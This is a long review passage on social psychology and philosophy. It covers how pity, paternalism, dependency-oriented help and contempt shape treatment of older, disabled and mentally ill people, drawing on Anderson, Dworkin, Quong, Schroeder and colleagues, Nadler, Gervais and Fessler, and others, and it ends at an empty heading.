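Older Americans receive both help and neglect, as the BIAS map predicts for pitied groups. Cuddy and colleagues note that volunteers bring them meals and visit those who are lonely or ill, but that older people who want to work have trouble finding and keeping jobs, and that many feel pressure to retire.

In medicine, the same people may both help and exclude older patients. In one study that Cuddy and colleagues review, researchers analysed recorded consultations and found that physicians were less respectful and supportive toward patients over 65 than toward younger ones, and gave the older patients less detailed information. Other studies in their review found that physicians often overlooked or misdiagnosed older patients' illnesses, and that depressed older patients were more likely to get drugs instead of psychotherapy.

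A belief that someone is incapable could lead people both to help him and to exclude him. It gives them a reason to do things for him, but it also makes explaining his options or offering him a job seem pointless. A doctor might treat an old man's pneumonia with great care and discuss it only with his daughter. But the belief could have these effects without any pity, and some of the exclusion has other likely causes. Cuddy and colleagues themselves attribute doctors' reluctance to discuss dying with older patients to the doctors' own discomfort.

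Pity may also make people less capable. Cuddy and colleagues cite work with older patients in which expressions of pity from doctors and other specialists suggested to the patients that they were helpless. Some came to believe they were and grew less independent.

Disabled people face a similar combination of attitudes. According to research that Cuddy and colleagues summarise, others see them as moral and socially sensitive but incompetent, even at things their disability doesn't affect. Bogart, Rosa and Slepian (2019) describe more than 50 years of research on social distance, meaning how close a relationship people would accept with members of a group. Across several cultures, thousands of children and adults preferred more distance from people with missing limbs, sensory disabilities or paraplegia than from people without disabilities. In Weiner's research, people considered blindness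 one of the least controllable conditions, and such physical conditions drew pity and offers of help. People can evidently want to help someone they would rather not have as a neighbour or friend.

### Anderson's argument against help given from pity

In *What is the Point of Equality?*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1999) argues that help given from pity can wrong the people who receive it, even when it does them good. She is criticising a family of theories that she calls luck egalitarianism. Arneson (1999), whose work she criticises, summarises their aim as removing, so far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. A state run on this principle would compensate a citizen for being born with a disability or with little talent, but not for gambling away his savings. It would therefore help much the same people whom Weiner's participants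 pitied.

Anderson objects to the reason for the payment. To qualify, a citizen has to show that he is worse off than others because of some deficiency, perhaps in his health, abilities or looks. When officials pay him on that ground, they endorse the comparison. Anderson imagines letters sent with the cheques, in which the state tells disabled, untalented and unattractive citizens how sorry it is that nature gave them so much less than everyone else. To take the money on those terms, the recipients would have to accept a public judgement that they are inferior. She argues that such a policy expresses pity and fails to respect them as equals.

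She contrasts pity with compassion, which responds to suffering itself and doesn't require comparing the sufferer to anyone. Pity rests on a comparison between the onlooker's condition and the other person's, and it becomes condescending when the onlooker takes pride in his own. In her view, compassion does not lead to equality either, because it gives no reason to do more once the suffering has ended.

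Anderson would instead base claims to help on what people need to take part in society as equals, an ideal she calls democratic equality. A man who uses a wheelchair can demand a ramp at the courthouse because citizens need to be able to get into courthouses. His claim holds even if he is content, so he does not have to argue that his life is sad.

The best reply on behalf of pity starts from the recipient's need. A diabetic who can't afford insulin may die unless someone buys it for her. She might reasonably resent a neighbour's condescension and still want the neighbour to buy it. People can also feel concern for someone without having a low opinion of them. A doctor who thinks blindness is bad to suffer, and works to prevent it, is judging a condition and not the worth of blind people. On this view, a state can compensate people for bad luck without looking down on them.

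Some people's needs are also hard to explain in terms of equal participation. The notes for *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, a Pomona College course that covers Anderson's article, give the example of people who could not live as social equals even with health care, such as those with terminal conditions. The notes suggest that Anderson should accept humanitarian reasons, unrelated to equality, for looking after them.

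Much of this reply is compatible with Anderson's position. She doesn't deny that help given from pity relieves need, and she uses "compassion" for concern that involves no judgement of inferiority. The remaining disagreement is whether a policy of compensating people for bad luck can be compassionate in her sense. That seems easier when officials assess a need, such as for insulin, than when they have to decide who is untalented or unattractive enough to qualify.

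Research on blame also gives her argument some support, though it counts against relying on compassion as well as pity. Yeung and Feldman's participants felt less sympathy and were less inclined to donate when they thought people had control over their condition. A man who had gambled away his savings could therefore expect less help from people moved by either feeling. Anderson's guarantee would still cover him if he was a law-abiding citizen, because it does not depend on how anyone feels about him.

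## Paternalism: overruling people for their own good

A neighbour who buys insulin for a diabetic woman leaves her to decide whether to take it. If he also threw away her biscuits because he thought they were bad for her, he would be overruling her for her own good. Some philosophers think this would be paternalistic because it interferes with her choices, and others because he has a low opinion of her ability to make them.

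### Interference or a low opinion

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person treats another paternalistically if he:

- interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy,
- does so without that person's consent, and
- does so only because he believes it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their good.

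Acting without consent is broader than acting against someone's wishes. The diabetic woman has not consented even if she never notices the biscuits are gone. Interference includes not only force but also lying to people and withholding information they have a right to, so a doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient distress can meet all three conditions.

Dworkin admits that some cases are hard to classify. He describes a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money and leaves that child's inheritance to a sibling, with instructions to use it for the child's benefit. The child has no legal claim to the money, so the father has not obviously interfered with anyone's liberty, yet the arrangement looks paternalistic. The word "only" also makes mixed motives hard to classify. A legislature may require motorcycle helmets partly to protect riders and partly to save on hospital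 bills. On a strict reading, the law would not be paternalistic at all, because protecting riders was not its only purpose.

Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), defines an act as paternalistic if it aims to benefit someone and rests on a negative judgement of that person's ability to advance their own interests. The act need not interfere with the person. The father's will clearly qualifies. Sládeček (2024), in *What Is Wrong with Anti-Paternalism?*, discusses parents who choose their child's food. Their choice is paternalistic, whether or not she likes the food, because they believe she lacks the reason or the will to choose in her own interest.

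The two accounts also disagree about a man who is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, an example that goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. Suppose nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese, so a bystander grabs him. Dworkin considers this paternalistic because the bystander interferes without the man's consent and for his own good. Quong doesn't, because the man lacks information and the bystander has no reason to doubt his judgement.

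On Quong's account, paternalism is wrong because it demeans an adult to treat him as though he couldn't rationally pursue his own good. Critics answer that some people do choose badly, and that acting on a well-supported judgement about someone can't be wrong merely because the judgement is unflattering. A defender of Quong could reply that being right about a man's weaknesses doesn't give anyone authority over him. Even if his sister knows that he always falls for unsuitable women, it isn't her place to send one of them away. But this reply depends on the sister's action as well as her judgement, so it brings back the interference in Dworkin's definition.

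### A child, a woman with dementia and a motorcyclist

If a six-year-old refuses a vaccination and her father holds her arm still, both accounts call this paternalistic, but neither implies that it is wrong. Mill thought the burden of proof falls on those who object to paternalism when it concerns a child, and on the paternalist when it concerns an adult of sound mind. The father's low opinion of her judgement is also accurate, so it does not demean her. Teenagers are a harder case, because the law can require a minor to have a blood transfusion that her religion forbids, and a girl of sixteen may understand the consequences as well as her doctors do.

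Suppose a woman of eighty with dementia tries to leave the house on a winter night to collect her children from school, and her fifty-year-old daughter locks the door. Locking the door meets Dworkin's conditions and rests on the kind of judgement Quong describes, but here the judgement is correct. Dementia does not usually remove every ability at once, though. The same woman may still know that she dislikes the day centre and prefers her red cardigan. If her daughter overrules her about these too, she is treating her mother as incapable of decisions she can still make, and Quong's complaint applies.

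A competent adult who rides a motorcycle without a helmet has the strongest complaint of the three. Dworkin distinguishes weak and strong paternalist defences of a law that makes him wear one. A weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, so he would force a helmet on a rider who really prefers safety to convenience. A strong paternalist would also force one on a rider who prefers to feel the wind in his hair, because he thinks that preference is mistaken. Quong's assessment of the law depends largely on what the legislators think of riders. If they believe that riders can't weigh a risk even when they know the figures, the law expresses a low opinion of adults who may have weighed it carefully.

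### Interference without pity

A man can pity his disabled neighbour for years without interfering in her life. He may do nothing, or only bring her the shopping she asks for. People also interfere without pity. An official who drafts a seat-belt law need not feel sorry for drivers, who have suffered no misfortune. A philosophy department that makes its students take logic doesn't pity them, and an editor might hide a cruel review from a novelist she considers a genius.

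Pity and paternalism often occur together because both can involve seeing someone as less capable. But people can feel pity without intervening, or intervene while feeling irritation instead of concern. For example, a woman who takes charge of her husband's wages because he gambles may be furious with him.

### Judged capacity and the kind of help people choose

*Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself* (Schroeder, Waytz and Epley, 2017) reports nine experiments on how people's beliefs about others' capacity for self-control, planning and rational thought affect the help they choose. The experiments compared "paternalistic" aid, such as food or a ban on unhealthy products, with "agentic" aid, such as cash or information, which leaves more of the choice to the recipient. In an example from Behavioral Scientist's *The Paradox of Helping*, a homeless person asks for lunch money,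 and people may prefer to hand over part of a sandwich, though they would give a friend the cash.

This use of "paternalistic" is looser than Dworkin's, because offering someone half a sandwich doesn't take away any choice they had before. The offer does fit Quong's account if the giver chose food because he expected the other person to waste money.

The second experiment varied perceived capacity and need separately. The researchers told 202 American online participants about an invented African country called Nia. Some read that 86% of its people were literate, and others that 14% were illiterate. Other statistics were also worded to make the people sound more or less capable without changing the facts. The researchers also described the people as either desperately poor or not especially needy. Each participant then divided a 25-cent bonus between themselves, GiveDirectly, which transfers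 cash to poor people, and the Red Cross, which the researchers presented as a charity that provides goods.

Participants gave GiveDirectly an average of 2 cents more than the Red Cross when the people of Nia sounded capable, and 1 cent less when they sounded incapable (p = .04). Greater need had no reliable effect on how participants split the money, but it raised the total donated from 7 cents to 10. Sounding capable did not raise the total. The experiment didn't measure pity, but if pity responds to misfortune, the result suggests that it may affect how much donors give more than how much control they keep over the gift. The effects of need and capability were not fully separate, because participants also thought that cash would work better for needier people, which the researchers had not predicted.

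In a larger experiment with more money at stake, 518 visitors to a Chicago museum voted on which charity should receive $1,000 from an anonymous donor. Of those who heard the recipients described as ambitious entrepreneurs, 46.3% chose GiveDirectly over Oxfam, compared with 37.5% of those who heard about hungry, resigned people living in dirty huts. However, visitors may have been matching the aid to the need, since entrepreneurs need capital and hungry people need food. The researchers consider this unlikely but do not rule it out.

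In four further experiments, participants chose which of two policies would be more effective, either for themselves or for someone else. The pairs included banning high-cholesterol fast food versus printing calorie counts, and requiring vaccinations versus recommending them. The table gives the average number of paternalistic policies chosen.

| Participants | Policy choices | For oneself | For another adult | For a schoolchild |
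|---|---|---|---|---|
| 162 online participants | 5 | 1.77 | 2.36 | not asked |
| 98 online participants | 5 | 1.58 | 2.58 | not asked |
| 288 employees | 6 | 1.69 | 2.33 | 3.89 |
| 150 University of Chicago students | 7 | 3.28 | 3.57 | 5.09 |

In the first of these surveys, people who chose for others imagined being a state governor, so feeling powerful might have made them more paternalistic. The researchers removed that difference in the second survey by asking each person to choose both for themselves and for an average citizen. The gap remained. For example, 25.5% thought the fast-food ban would work better than calorie counts for themselves, but 44.9% thought so for the average citizen.

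Schroeder and colleagues attribute the gap to people's belief that they are more capable than others. Participants in all four surveys rated themselves as more capable, but this belief statistically accounted for the preference in only two, those with 162 online participants and 288 employees. Among the Chicago students, it helped explain why they chose more paternalistic policies for children than for adults, but not why they chose more for students at another university than for themselves. The researchers accept that other causes must be involved. One possibility is that people know more about their own lives than about other people's. Someone with no debts can truthfully say that a limit on his credit card would do little for him, without thinking that other people are weak-willed.

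People also become more willing to accept limits on themselves after a lapse. Participants surveyed after Thanksgiving dinner rated their own mental capacity lower than those surveyed before it, and they rated policies such as smaller restaurant portions as more effective for themselves (3.99 against 3.50 on a seven-point scale). Their ratings of calorie counts and advertising campaigns were higher by almost as much (4.48 against 4.11), but that difference was not statistically significant. A large meal may therefore make people favour any measure against obesity.

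The last experiment tested the reverse, whether the kind of aid people receive affects how capable they seem. The 210 participants read about two refugee families. The UN refugee agency gave one family cash and the other food and shelter that the agency had chosen. Participants judged the family that received goods to be less mentally capable, rating it 4.58 against 5.13 for the family that received cash. This inference was reasonable, because they had read that a staff member had assessed each family and chosen the most effective aid. But observers will make the same inference when an organisation gives goods out of habit, and its recipients will then look less capable to the next donor.

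### Help that keeps people dependent

The psychologist Arie Nadler proposed in *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations* (2002) that a high-status group may use help to establish its dominance. His model separates dependency-oriented help, which gives people the full solution to a problem, from autonomy-oriented help, which gives them tools or hints to solve it themselves. A teacher gives dependency-oriented help by writing out a pupil's answer, and autonomy-oriented help by explaining the method. He predicted that low-status groups will accept dependency-oriented help while the hierarchy seems stable and legitimate, and resent it once they believe they could become equals.

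Nadler and Halabi, in *Intergroup Helping as Status Relations* (2006), tested how people react to such help. In their first experiment, the researchers told 67 Israeli students that they belonged to a group with weaker "integrative" ability, a made-up label. Some were told that this classification rarely changed, and others that it might change from test to test. After the students did badly on a set of anagrams, half of them received an unrequested note from a member of the supposedly abler group, offering help and giving the answers to four of the hardest.

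Among students who received the note, those who thought the ranking could change felt worse than those who thought it was fixed, with average moods of 3.20 and 4.58 on a seven-point scale. Without the note, the averages were 4.10 and 4.80. Among the few students who wrote back, all three who had received help and thought the ranking could change sent some version of "thanks, but I can handle it myself", while the six who had received help and thought it was fixed sent thanks and friendly hopes.

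The second experiment used a real hierarchy. The researchers gave 71 Arab-Israeli high school students a set of problems from a university entrance test, and the experimenter quietly pointed out four answers. He introduced himself as Jewish to half of them and as Arab to the other half. After help from the "Jewish" experimenter, students who had read that the gap in test scores between Arabs and Jews was narrowing felt worse (4.26 against 5.48) and rated Jews less favourably (2.75 against 4.33) than students who had read that the gap was constant. When the helper seemed to be an Arab, neither difference was significant.

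These two experiments show that unrequested help can offend people who hope to rise, but neither compares the two kinds of help. The researchers compared them in a fourth experiment, with pupils from competing high schools. Pupils who identified strongly with the lower-status school asked for the least help when they thought its position could change and the help offered was dependency-oriented.

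In *Defensive Helping* (2009), members of a high-status group who thought their position was insecure gave dependency-oriented help to the lower-status group. Participants offered autonomy-oriented help instead when the experimenters first reminded them of an identity they shared with the other group. Beliefs about ability alone do not easily explain this change, since a shared identity does not make anyone better at a task. The change fits Nadler's claim that some help protects the helper's position, although people may also think more highly of those they see as part of their own group.

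Wanting dominance does not always lead people to help more, however. Halabi, Dovidio and Nadler (2008) asked 99 Jewish participants how likely they were to help Arab and Jewish students. Those who more strongly favoured hierarchy between groups said they were less likely to help Arab students.

Low expectations can also affect people before anyone has offered them help. Chernyak-Hai, Halabi and Nadler (2017), in *Gendered help*, found that women who fail at something people consider masculine may expect others to think poorly of their abilities and to solve the problem for them.

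### Affection as a way of keeping power

In *The Velvet Glove* (1994), the sociologist Mary Jackman argues that across whole societies, dominant groups preserve inequality less by open coercion than by persuasion and affection. Paternalism lets them present an unequal arrangement as natural and even protective, and it makes subordinates more likely to comply. A master who thinks of his servants as family can refuse them higher wages and still believe he is looking after them.

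In *The Ideological Molds of Paternalism and Conflict*, Jackman questions many researchers' assumption that people who support policies against a group must dislike it. Jackman suggests in *Ideology and Social Control* that dominant groups mainly want to avoid conflict. If so, open hostility would be a poor strategy because it invites resistance, while friendliness gives subordinates something to lose.

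Peter Glick and Susan Fiske, who also worked on the stereotype content model, distinguish hostile sexism from benevolent sexism, in which men offer women protection, idealisation and affection. They argue that both forms involve paternalism and a belief that the sexes differ in nature, and that both support men's dominance. A critical magazine article, Salvo's *Feminism Turns Kindness into Oppression*, asks what rape could have in common with opening a door for a woman. The objection has some force against anyone who infers sexism from a single courtesy, since a man may hold doors for everybody. The theory is more plausible when applied to a pattern of behaviour, as when a man insists on carrying a colleague's luggage and then resents her for leading the meeting.

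That pattern illustrates the most important claim in both accounts, that the warmth depends on deference. The dominant group is kind to subordinates while they accept their place and turns hostile if they resist. This would make paternalism toward a pitied group much less safe than it looks.

The evidence that resistance ends the warmth is suggestive but mostly indirect. Jackman's data come from a survey of Americans in the 1970s, which can show that people feel warmly toward a group while opposing its equality. To show that the warmth ends when the group resists, researchers would have to measure the same people's feelings before and after a challenge. The 2002 stereotype ratings have the same limitation. Respondents rated housewives as warmer than feminists, as the theory would predict, but that difference could exist without anyone having changed their opinion of either group.

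In the experiments with invented groups, people rated a group as colder after learning that it competed with others. But competing is not quite the same as refusing to defer, and participants had no earlier affection for these groups to withdraw. *Defensive Helping* suggests a different reaction to a challenge, since threatened participants responded with a more controlling kind of help, though it may have been hostile in effect.

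Warmth also tends to fall when equals quarrel. A man may feel less fond of a friend who refuses him a favour, even if he never wanted to dominate her. To support Jackman or Glick and Fiske, a study would have to show that people withdraw more warmth from a subordinate who resists than from an equal who resists. Some paternalists' affection also doesn't depend on compliance. Many parents constantly overrule their children and still love them through years of defiance.

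### When someone really can't decide

The case for paternalism is strongest for people whose ability to choose is impaired. Many opponents of paternalism accept the soft version. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines this as the view that paternalism can be justified only when the person's choice of the restricted action was not substantially voluntary. A soft paternalist may stop a man from crossing a bridge he doesn't know is damaged, because he has not chosen to fall into the river. Once he knows about the damage, a soft paternalist must let him go on, even if he means to kill himself, while a hard paternalist may sometimes still stop him.

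Dworkin describes a narrower form of soft paternalism, which permits interference only to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts. This is enough in the bridge case, where an interpreter could find this out in a minute, but not for the woman who sets out at night to collect her grown-up children, because she will have forgotten any explanation by the next evening. Under Arneson's wording, her daughter may keep protecting her for as long as her mother doesn't understand what she is doing.

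Some philosophers also defend overruling people who are competent. In the early essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin starts from Mill's principle that society may restrict an adult's liberty only to protect others, but argues that interference for a person's own good can be justified in a significant range of cases. Mill himself made an exception for contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery, since these would end the freedom that his principle protects. Another defence appeals to what people would agree to in advance. Someone who knows he is prone to depression might accept that others may stop him from killing himself until they can find out whether he is ill.

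Followers of Kant reject most arguments for paternalism because they hold that an adult has the right to make his own decisions, even mistaken ones, and that overriding him treats him as a mere means to his own good. It may also be impossible to measure the benefit of overruling someone without settling this dispute. If being able to run one's own life is part of a good life, a man whose family has taken over his affairs may be worse off even though he is healthier and richer.

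The argument from impairment depends on whether a person is competent enough to make a decision, not on whether someone else is more competent. A surgeon knows far more about a hip operation than her patient does, but he may refuse it if he understands what it involves. Her greater knowledge is a reason to advise him. By the same reasoning, an AGI's superior intelligence alone would not justify overriding competent people to make them happy.

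Deciding who has enough ability is difficult, and Schroeder and colleagues' findings suggest that helpers can get it wrong. People judged the same population differently when the researchers reworded the statistics, and they thought less of a family because of the aid it received. A nurse who sees a patient's relatives make all his decisions may conclude that he can't make any. She would learn more by asking him to explain a particular choice and its likely consequences.

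Nadler's distinction also matters for people whose incapacity is real but partial. The daughter could take over all of her mother's housekeeping, or she could label the cupboards and lay out the ingredients so that her mother can still cook. Instead of locking the front door, she could fit an alarm that would wake her before her mother reached the street.

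## Contempt and disgust, and what turns pity into them

If the woman with dementia gets out of the house, a man who feels sorry for her may walk her home. A driver may be angry because she stepped in front of his car, some teenagers may laugh at her nightdress, a shopper may recoil from its smell, and most people may pass without thinking about her. Anger, contempt, disgust and indifference can all make someone unkind to her, but they differ in what they are about, what they lead people to do, and whether people who feel them treat her as able to answer for her conduct.

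| Reaction | What it is about | What it moves people to do | Does the target still count as answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | A wrong or injury that someone has caused | Confront the person and demand a change | Yes |
| Contempt | A person's low worth | Exclude, belittle or exploit the person | Sometimes |
| Disgust | Something offensive or contaminating, which need not be a person | Get away from it or get rid of it | The question need not arise |
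| Indifference | Nothing about the person in particular | Nothing, unless the person is useful or in the way | The question does not arise |

### Demanding a change and giving up on someone

Angry people usually want something from the wrongdoer. Roseman (2018), in *Functions of anger in the emotion system*, quotes someone describing the man who threw them out in childhood with nowhere to go. This person wants to scream and break things, but also wants the man to take responsibility and understand what he did. Wanting that from someone who couldn't understand would make little sense.

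According to *Contempt*, a review of the research, people tend to feel contempt when they judge the character of a person or group to be bad and unlikely to improve, and they then try to exclude the target. The main evidence comes from a 2007 study by Agneta Fischer and Ira Roseman, which Gervais and Fessler (2017) summarise in *On the deep structure of social affect*. Over several days, people's anger gave way to contempt. People who recalled feeling contempt had wanted to reject, exclude or belittle the other person. They had also wanted to coerce the person or attack them verbally, so the contrast with anger is a matter of degree. These reports relied on memory, and people may be more likely to call a feeling contempt if it ended a relationship.

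Showing contempt also affects what onlookers think of the target. Melwani and Barsade (2011) describe two functions that theorists have proposed for contempt: excluding the target and lowering the target's status. A manager who rolls her eyes whenever a trainee speaks tells everyone else in the room that they needn't listen to him either.

*Rejecting the Unworthy* (Roseman, 2018) places contempt and disgust in the same family of emotions, in which contempt moves other people away and disgust rejects anything offensive, including objects and events. For example, a nurse can be disgusted by a patient's wound and still think highly of the patient.

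Contempt is hardest to distinguish from indifference, because both can lead people to ignore someone. Two executives might never greet the woman who cleans their offices, one because he has never thought about her and the other because he considers her beneath him. If they found her resting in the company president's chair, the indifferent man might simply ask for the chair, while the contemptuous man would be outraged that a cleaner had sat in it.

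### Three emotions and three moral codes

In *The CAD Triad Hypothesis*, Rozin, Lowery and colleagues (1999) proposed that, across cultures, contempt, anger and disgust are responses to violations of three different moral codes, taken from the anthropologist Richard Shweder. In their account, people feel anger when someone violates an individual's rights (autonomy), contempt when someone fails in their duties to the community or its hierarchy, and disgust when someone offends against purity or the sacred (divinity).

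*Disgust*, a textbook chapter, reproduces some of the community violations, including a cleaner who secretly sits in the company president's chair, an employee who criticises his boss, and an eight-year-old who talks to her teacher as she would to a friend. In each, someone of low status fails to defer. Jackman's account of paternalism implies that a dominant group's affection could turn into contempt when subordinates stop accepting their place. If failures to defer do draw contempt, that would help explain how this change happens.

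The link between disgust and divinity is in doubt. *CAD or MAD?* (2014) tested reactions to purity violations that contained no reminder of disease and found that people mostly responded with anger. Someone who calls a sacrilege "disgusting" may therefore just be angry. The same could be true of survey respondents who report disgust toward a group.

The three codes also leave out much of the contempt directed at groups judged low in competence. People may look down on a man because he can't read, even though he has broken no rule of his community. A theory of contempt therefore has to cover inability as well as wrongdoing.

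### Contempt as an absence of respect

The anthropologists Gervais and Fessler offer a theory that covers both. They distinguish an emotion, which is a short reaction to an event, from an attitude, which is a lasting estimate of another person's worth to oneself. A sentiment consists of an attitude and the emotions it makes more or less likely. Love is a sentiment because a mother who loves her son may feel joy when he visits, fear when he is late and anger when he drives drunk.

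On this theory, people respect someone who shows signs of being effective, either in practical matters or in living up to moral standards. Contempt is the absence of respect. A contemptuous person sees someone as worthless and beneath him, so he feels less compassion, guilt and shame toward them and is more prone to anger, disgust and amusement. He can cheat them without feeling bad, laugh when they fall over, and lose his temper when they cause a small inconvenience.

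This would explain why contempt seems cold in some studies and heated in others. Gervais and Fessler predict that people will think coldly of someone they despise but rarely meet, and will feel more anger and disgust if that person keeps getting in their way. It would also explain why researchers have struggled to find a facial expression for contempt. People often label a one-sided curl of the lip "contempt" when they choose from a list, but rarely use that word when they describe the expression in their own words. Some also choose "contempt" for a neutral face when the list has no better option.

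On this account, contempt also differs from hatred, because someone who hates a rival wants him to suffer, whereas someone who despises him merely doesn't mind if he does. Gervais and Fessler suggest that contempt therefore lies behind many supposed hate crimes, in which the attacker uses a victim he considers worthless to get money or impress his friends. In a commentary published with their article, Michal Bilewicz and colleagues report that contempt predicted adolescents' use of derogatory language about minorities better than hatred did.

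The commentators disagree about what kind of thing contempt is. Heather Adair and Peter Carruthers argue that a sentiment, as Gervais and Fessler define it, is only a pattern in someone's emotions and so cannot cause anything. They think the cause is the underlying attitude, which should be called contempt. Giner-Sorolla and Fischer (2017), in *Contempt, like any other social affect, can be an emotion*, accept that contempt can be a sentiment but think it can also be a short-lived emotion. *Constructing contempt* (2017) denies that contempt is a natural kind and argues that people construct the experience. Gervais and Fessler reply that an evolved system may depend on such construction.

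Whether contempt lasts matters more here than these disputes. If it is only a passing emotion, people should treat a despised group better once they calm down, but if it rests on a lasting judgement of the group's worth, they may go on treating the group just as badly. Contempt has been found to grow over several days, which favours the second possibility, though this finding comes from conflicts between individuals rather than attitudes to groups.

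### Whether contempt and disgust belong together

The stereotype content model predicts both contempt and disgust toward groups that seem cold and incompetent. Bilewicz and colleagues support this pairing. They consider disgust the closest emotional source of contempt and cite brain-imaging signs of disgust toward homeless people and drug addicts.

The standard questionnaires average contempt and disgust into one score, so they can't test whether the two go together. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013) measured them separately. In three studies in Australia and the United States, participants read about a crime, then rated how much contempt, disdain and scorn they felt, how disgusted and queasy they felt, and how angry they were.

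| Pair of emotions | Correlation in each of the three studies |
|---|---|
| Contempt and disgust | .49, .62, .57 |
| Contempt and anger | .59, .65, .60 |
| Disgust and anger | .80, .76, .64 |

Contempt and disgust were clearly correlated, but contempt correlated slightly more strongly with anger, and disgust and anger had the strongest correlation in every study. Correlation alone would therefore give researchers more reason to combine disgust with anger than with contempt. However, these participants were judging criminals, including child molesters and murderers. The emotions may be related differently when people judge a group they fault mainly for seeming incompetent.

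Pairing contempt with disgust makes more sense as a prediction about avoidance. In research that Gervais and Fessler review, a combined measure of contempt and disgust partly explained why people wanted to move away from another group, while anger explained why they wanted to move against it. This is a problem for the BIAS map, which predicts that contempt leads to attack as well as neglect. Some attacks on despised groups may come from anger, which the map leaves out.

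Combining the two emotions also hides differences in what would reduce them. A hostel that gives homeless men showers and clean clothes might remove much of other people's disgust, but it would do little to change the belief that the men are worthless. The model's prediction that a group judged cold and incompetent will attract both reactions is reasonable, but a single score for the two doesn't show which one people feel.

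### How pity could turn into contempt

Gervais and Fessler take the unusual view that pity is contempt combined with love. A man may love his brother and still look down on him for being unable to hold a job. They suggest that people commonly feel this affectionate contempt toward children. On this view, people who pity a group already lack respect for it, and only their affection keeps them from open contempt.

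Bilewicz and colleagues object that contempt is more than a lack of respect. People respect groups they see as competent, even enemies, so they don't respect a group they see as incompetent, whether or not they like it. They pity such a group if it seems warm, and feel contempt for it only if it seems cold. Bilewicz and colleagues add that three studies found correlations between respect and contempt ranging from −.12 to .71, whereas opposites should show a strong negative correlation.

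Part of this disagreement is about words, since both sides think affection separates pity from open contempt. But Gervais and Fessler's view also implies that people will show some signs of contempt toward those they pity. For example, relatives might discuss an old man's incontinence in front of him without embarrassment, as if his opinion of them didn't matter. The students in the 2002 survey reported little contempt for pitied groups, but the scale included words such as "hateful", so it would have missed this quieter contempt.

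Attitudes to welfare recipients illustrate how blame and a belief about resources might remove the affection in pity. Suppose a woman goes on welfare when her factory closes, and her neighbour pities her. Then he hears that she has turned down a job. Weiner's research would predict that he now pities her less and is angry with her. But he still sees her as someone who could act differently, and his anger might pass if she took the next job.

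Blame alone is therefore not enough to make the neighbour feel contempt. He also has to decide that the woman refused the job because of the sort of person she is. Gervais and Fessler, drawing on Fischer and Roseman's study, say that anger gives way to contempt when people attribute a wrong to the offender's character and have little control over the situation. The neighbour despises the woman because he thinks she will never work, which is in tension with blaming her because she could. But people often believe both, and can hold someone fully responsible while no longer expecting anything from her.

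The neighbour may also believe that his taxes pay for her benefits. In Gervais and Fessler's theory, a person who seems both worthless and costly attracts hatred and resentment as well as contempt. The neighbour might start to notice what she puts in her shopping basket. Gervais and Fessler also predict that contempt makes people gullible about bad news about the person they despise. Suppose he hears that she is claiming under two names. He loses little by believing a false rumour, because he never valued her as a friend, but if he dismisses a true one he may go on paying for a fraud. So he believes it, which gives him a further reason to blame her. Gervais and Fessler cite no experiment that tested this hypothesis.

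Cost alone can't explain the neighbour's contempt, though. Retired people also receive public money, yet most people pity or respect them, probably because they think pensioners have earned the money or can't be expected to work. Blame therefore affects whether people see a payment as a loss to everyone else, which makes the effects of blame and cost hard to separate. One test would be to compare reactions to a disabled man whose care is very expensive and a man who has squandered his inheritance but asks for nothing. If contempt comes mainly from resentment of the cost, people should feel more of it for the disabled man, which seems unlikely.

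Research on groups only partly supports this account. In Cuddy and colleagues' experiment with invented immigrants, contempt was the only emotion that participants did not direct at the predicted group. Students in the 2002 survey reported more pity than contempt even for the cluster that included welfare recipients. Blame and competition may add contempt to people's pity rather than replace the pity, or some people may feel pity and others contempt.

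### Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia

Görzig and Ryan (2022) found a much sharper contrast between two illnesses in *The different faces of mental illness stigma*. They recruited 60 people by approaching every sixth passer-by in a British shopping centre, leaving out anyone with a personal or family history of mental illness. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of three groups. Each group answered questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about how society sees and treats either people with Alzheimer's disease, people with schizophrenia or "the average mentally healthy individual".

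| Average rating | Alzheimer's disease | Schizophrenia | Mentally healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.98 |
| Warmth | 3.85 | 2.03 | 3.03 |
| Competition | 2.71 | 3.13 | 2.87 |
| Pity | 4.10 | 2.68 | 2.98 |
| Contempt | 2.15 | 3.88 | 2.48 |
| Help, protect | 3.70 | 2.24 | 2.80 |
| Fight, attack | 1.95 | 3.42 | 2.78 |
| Exclude, demean | 3.13 | 4.21 | 2.85 |

The two illnesses did not differ reliably in perceived competence, but they differed greatly in perceived warmth, and the emotions followed warmth as the stereotype content model predicts. Participants thought that society pitied people with schizophrenia no more than the average healthy person. Pity helped to explain the link between warmth and help, and contempt helped to explain the link between coldness and attack. Neither emotion explained the link between low competence and exclusion, which adds to doubts about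 whether pity leads to neglect.

Competition explained warmth much less well. The three groups did not differ reliably in how much they seemed to compete for resources and special treatment, and competition was not significantly correlated with warmth. If people with schizophrenia seem cold, it is apparently not because others think they take too much. With only 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and the averages lean in the predicted direction. But a modest difference in competition would only weakly explain a 1.8-point gap in warmth.

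Fear may be a better explanation. Görzig and Ryan note earlier findings that illnesses differ in how threatening they seem, how responsible people hold the sufferers, and how much fear, anger and pity they evoke. Someone who believes that people with schizophrenia are violent will see them as ill-disposed even if he loses nothing to them. The study can't test this because it measured neither fear nor blame. It also averaged contempt and disgust into one score, so the 3.88 for schizophrenia may reflect either.

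Angela Bahns, another commentator on Gervais and Fessler, would also question the direction of the explanation. She argues that people first classify a group as friend or foe and then adopt stereotypes that justify the classification. If so, participants might have rated people with schizophrenia as cold because society rejects them. Görzig and Ryan compared real illnesses and did not manipulate warmth, so their results fit either order.

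### Whether lower ability can justify contempt

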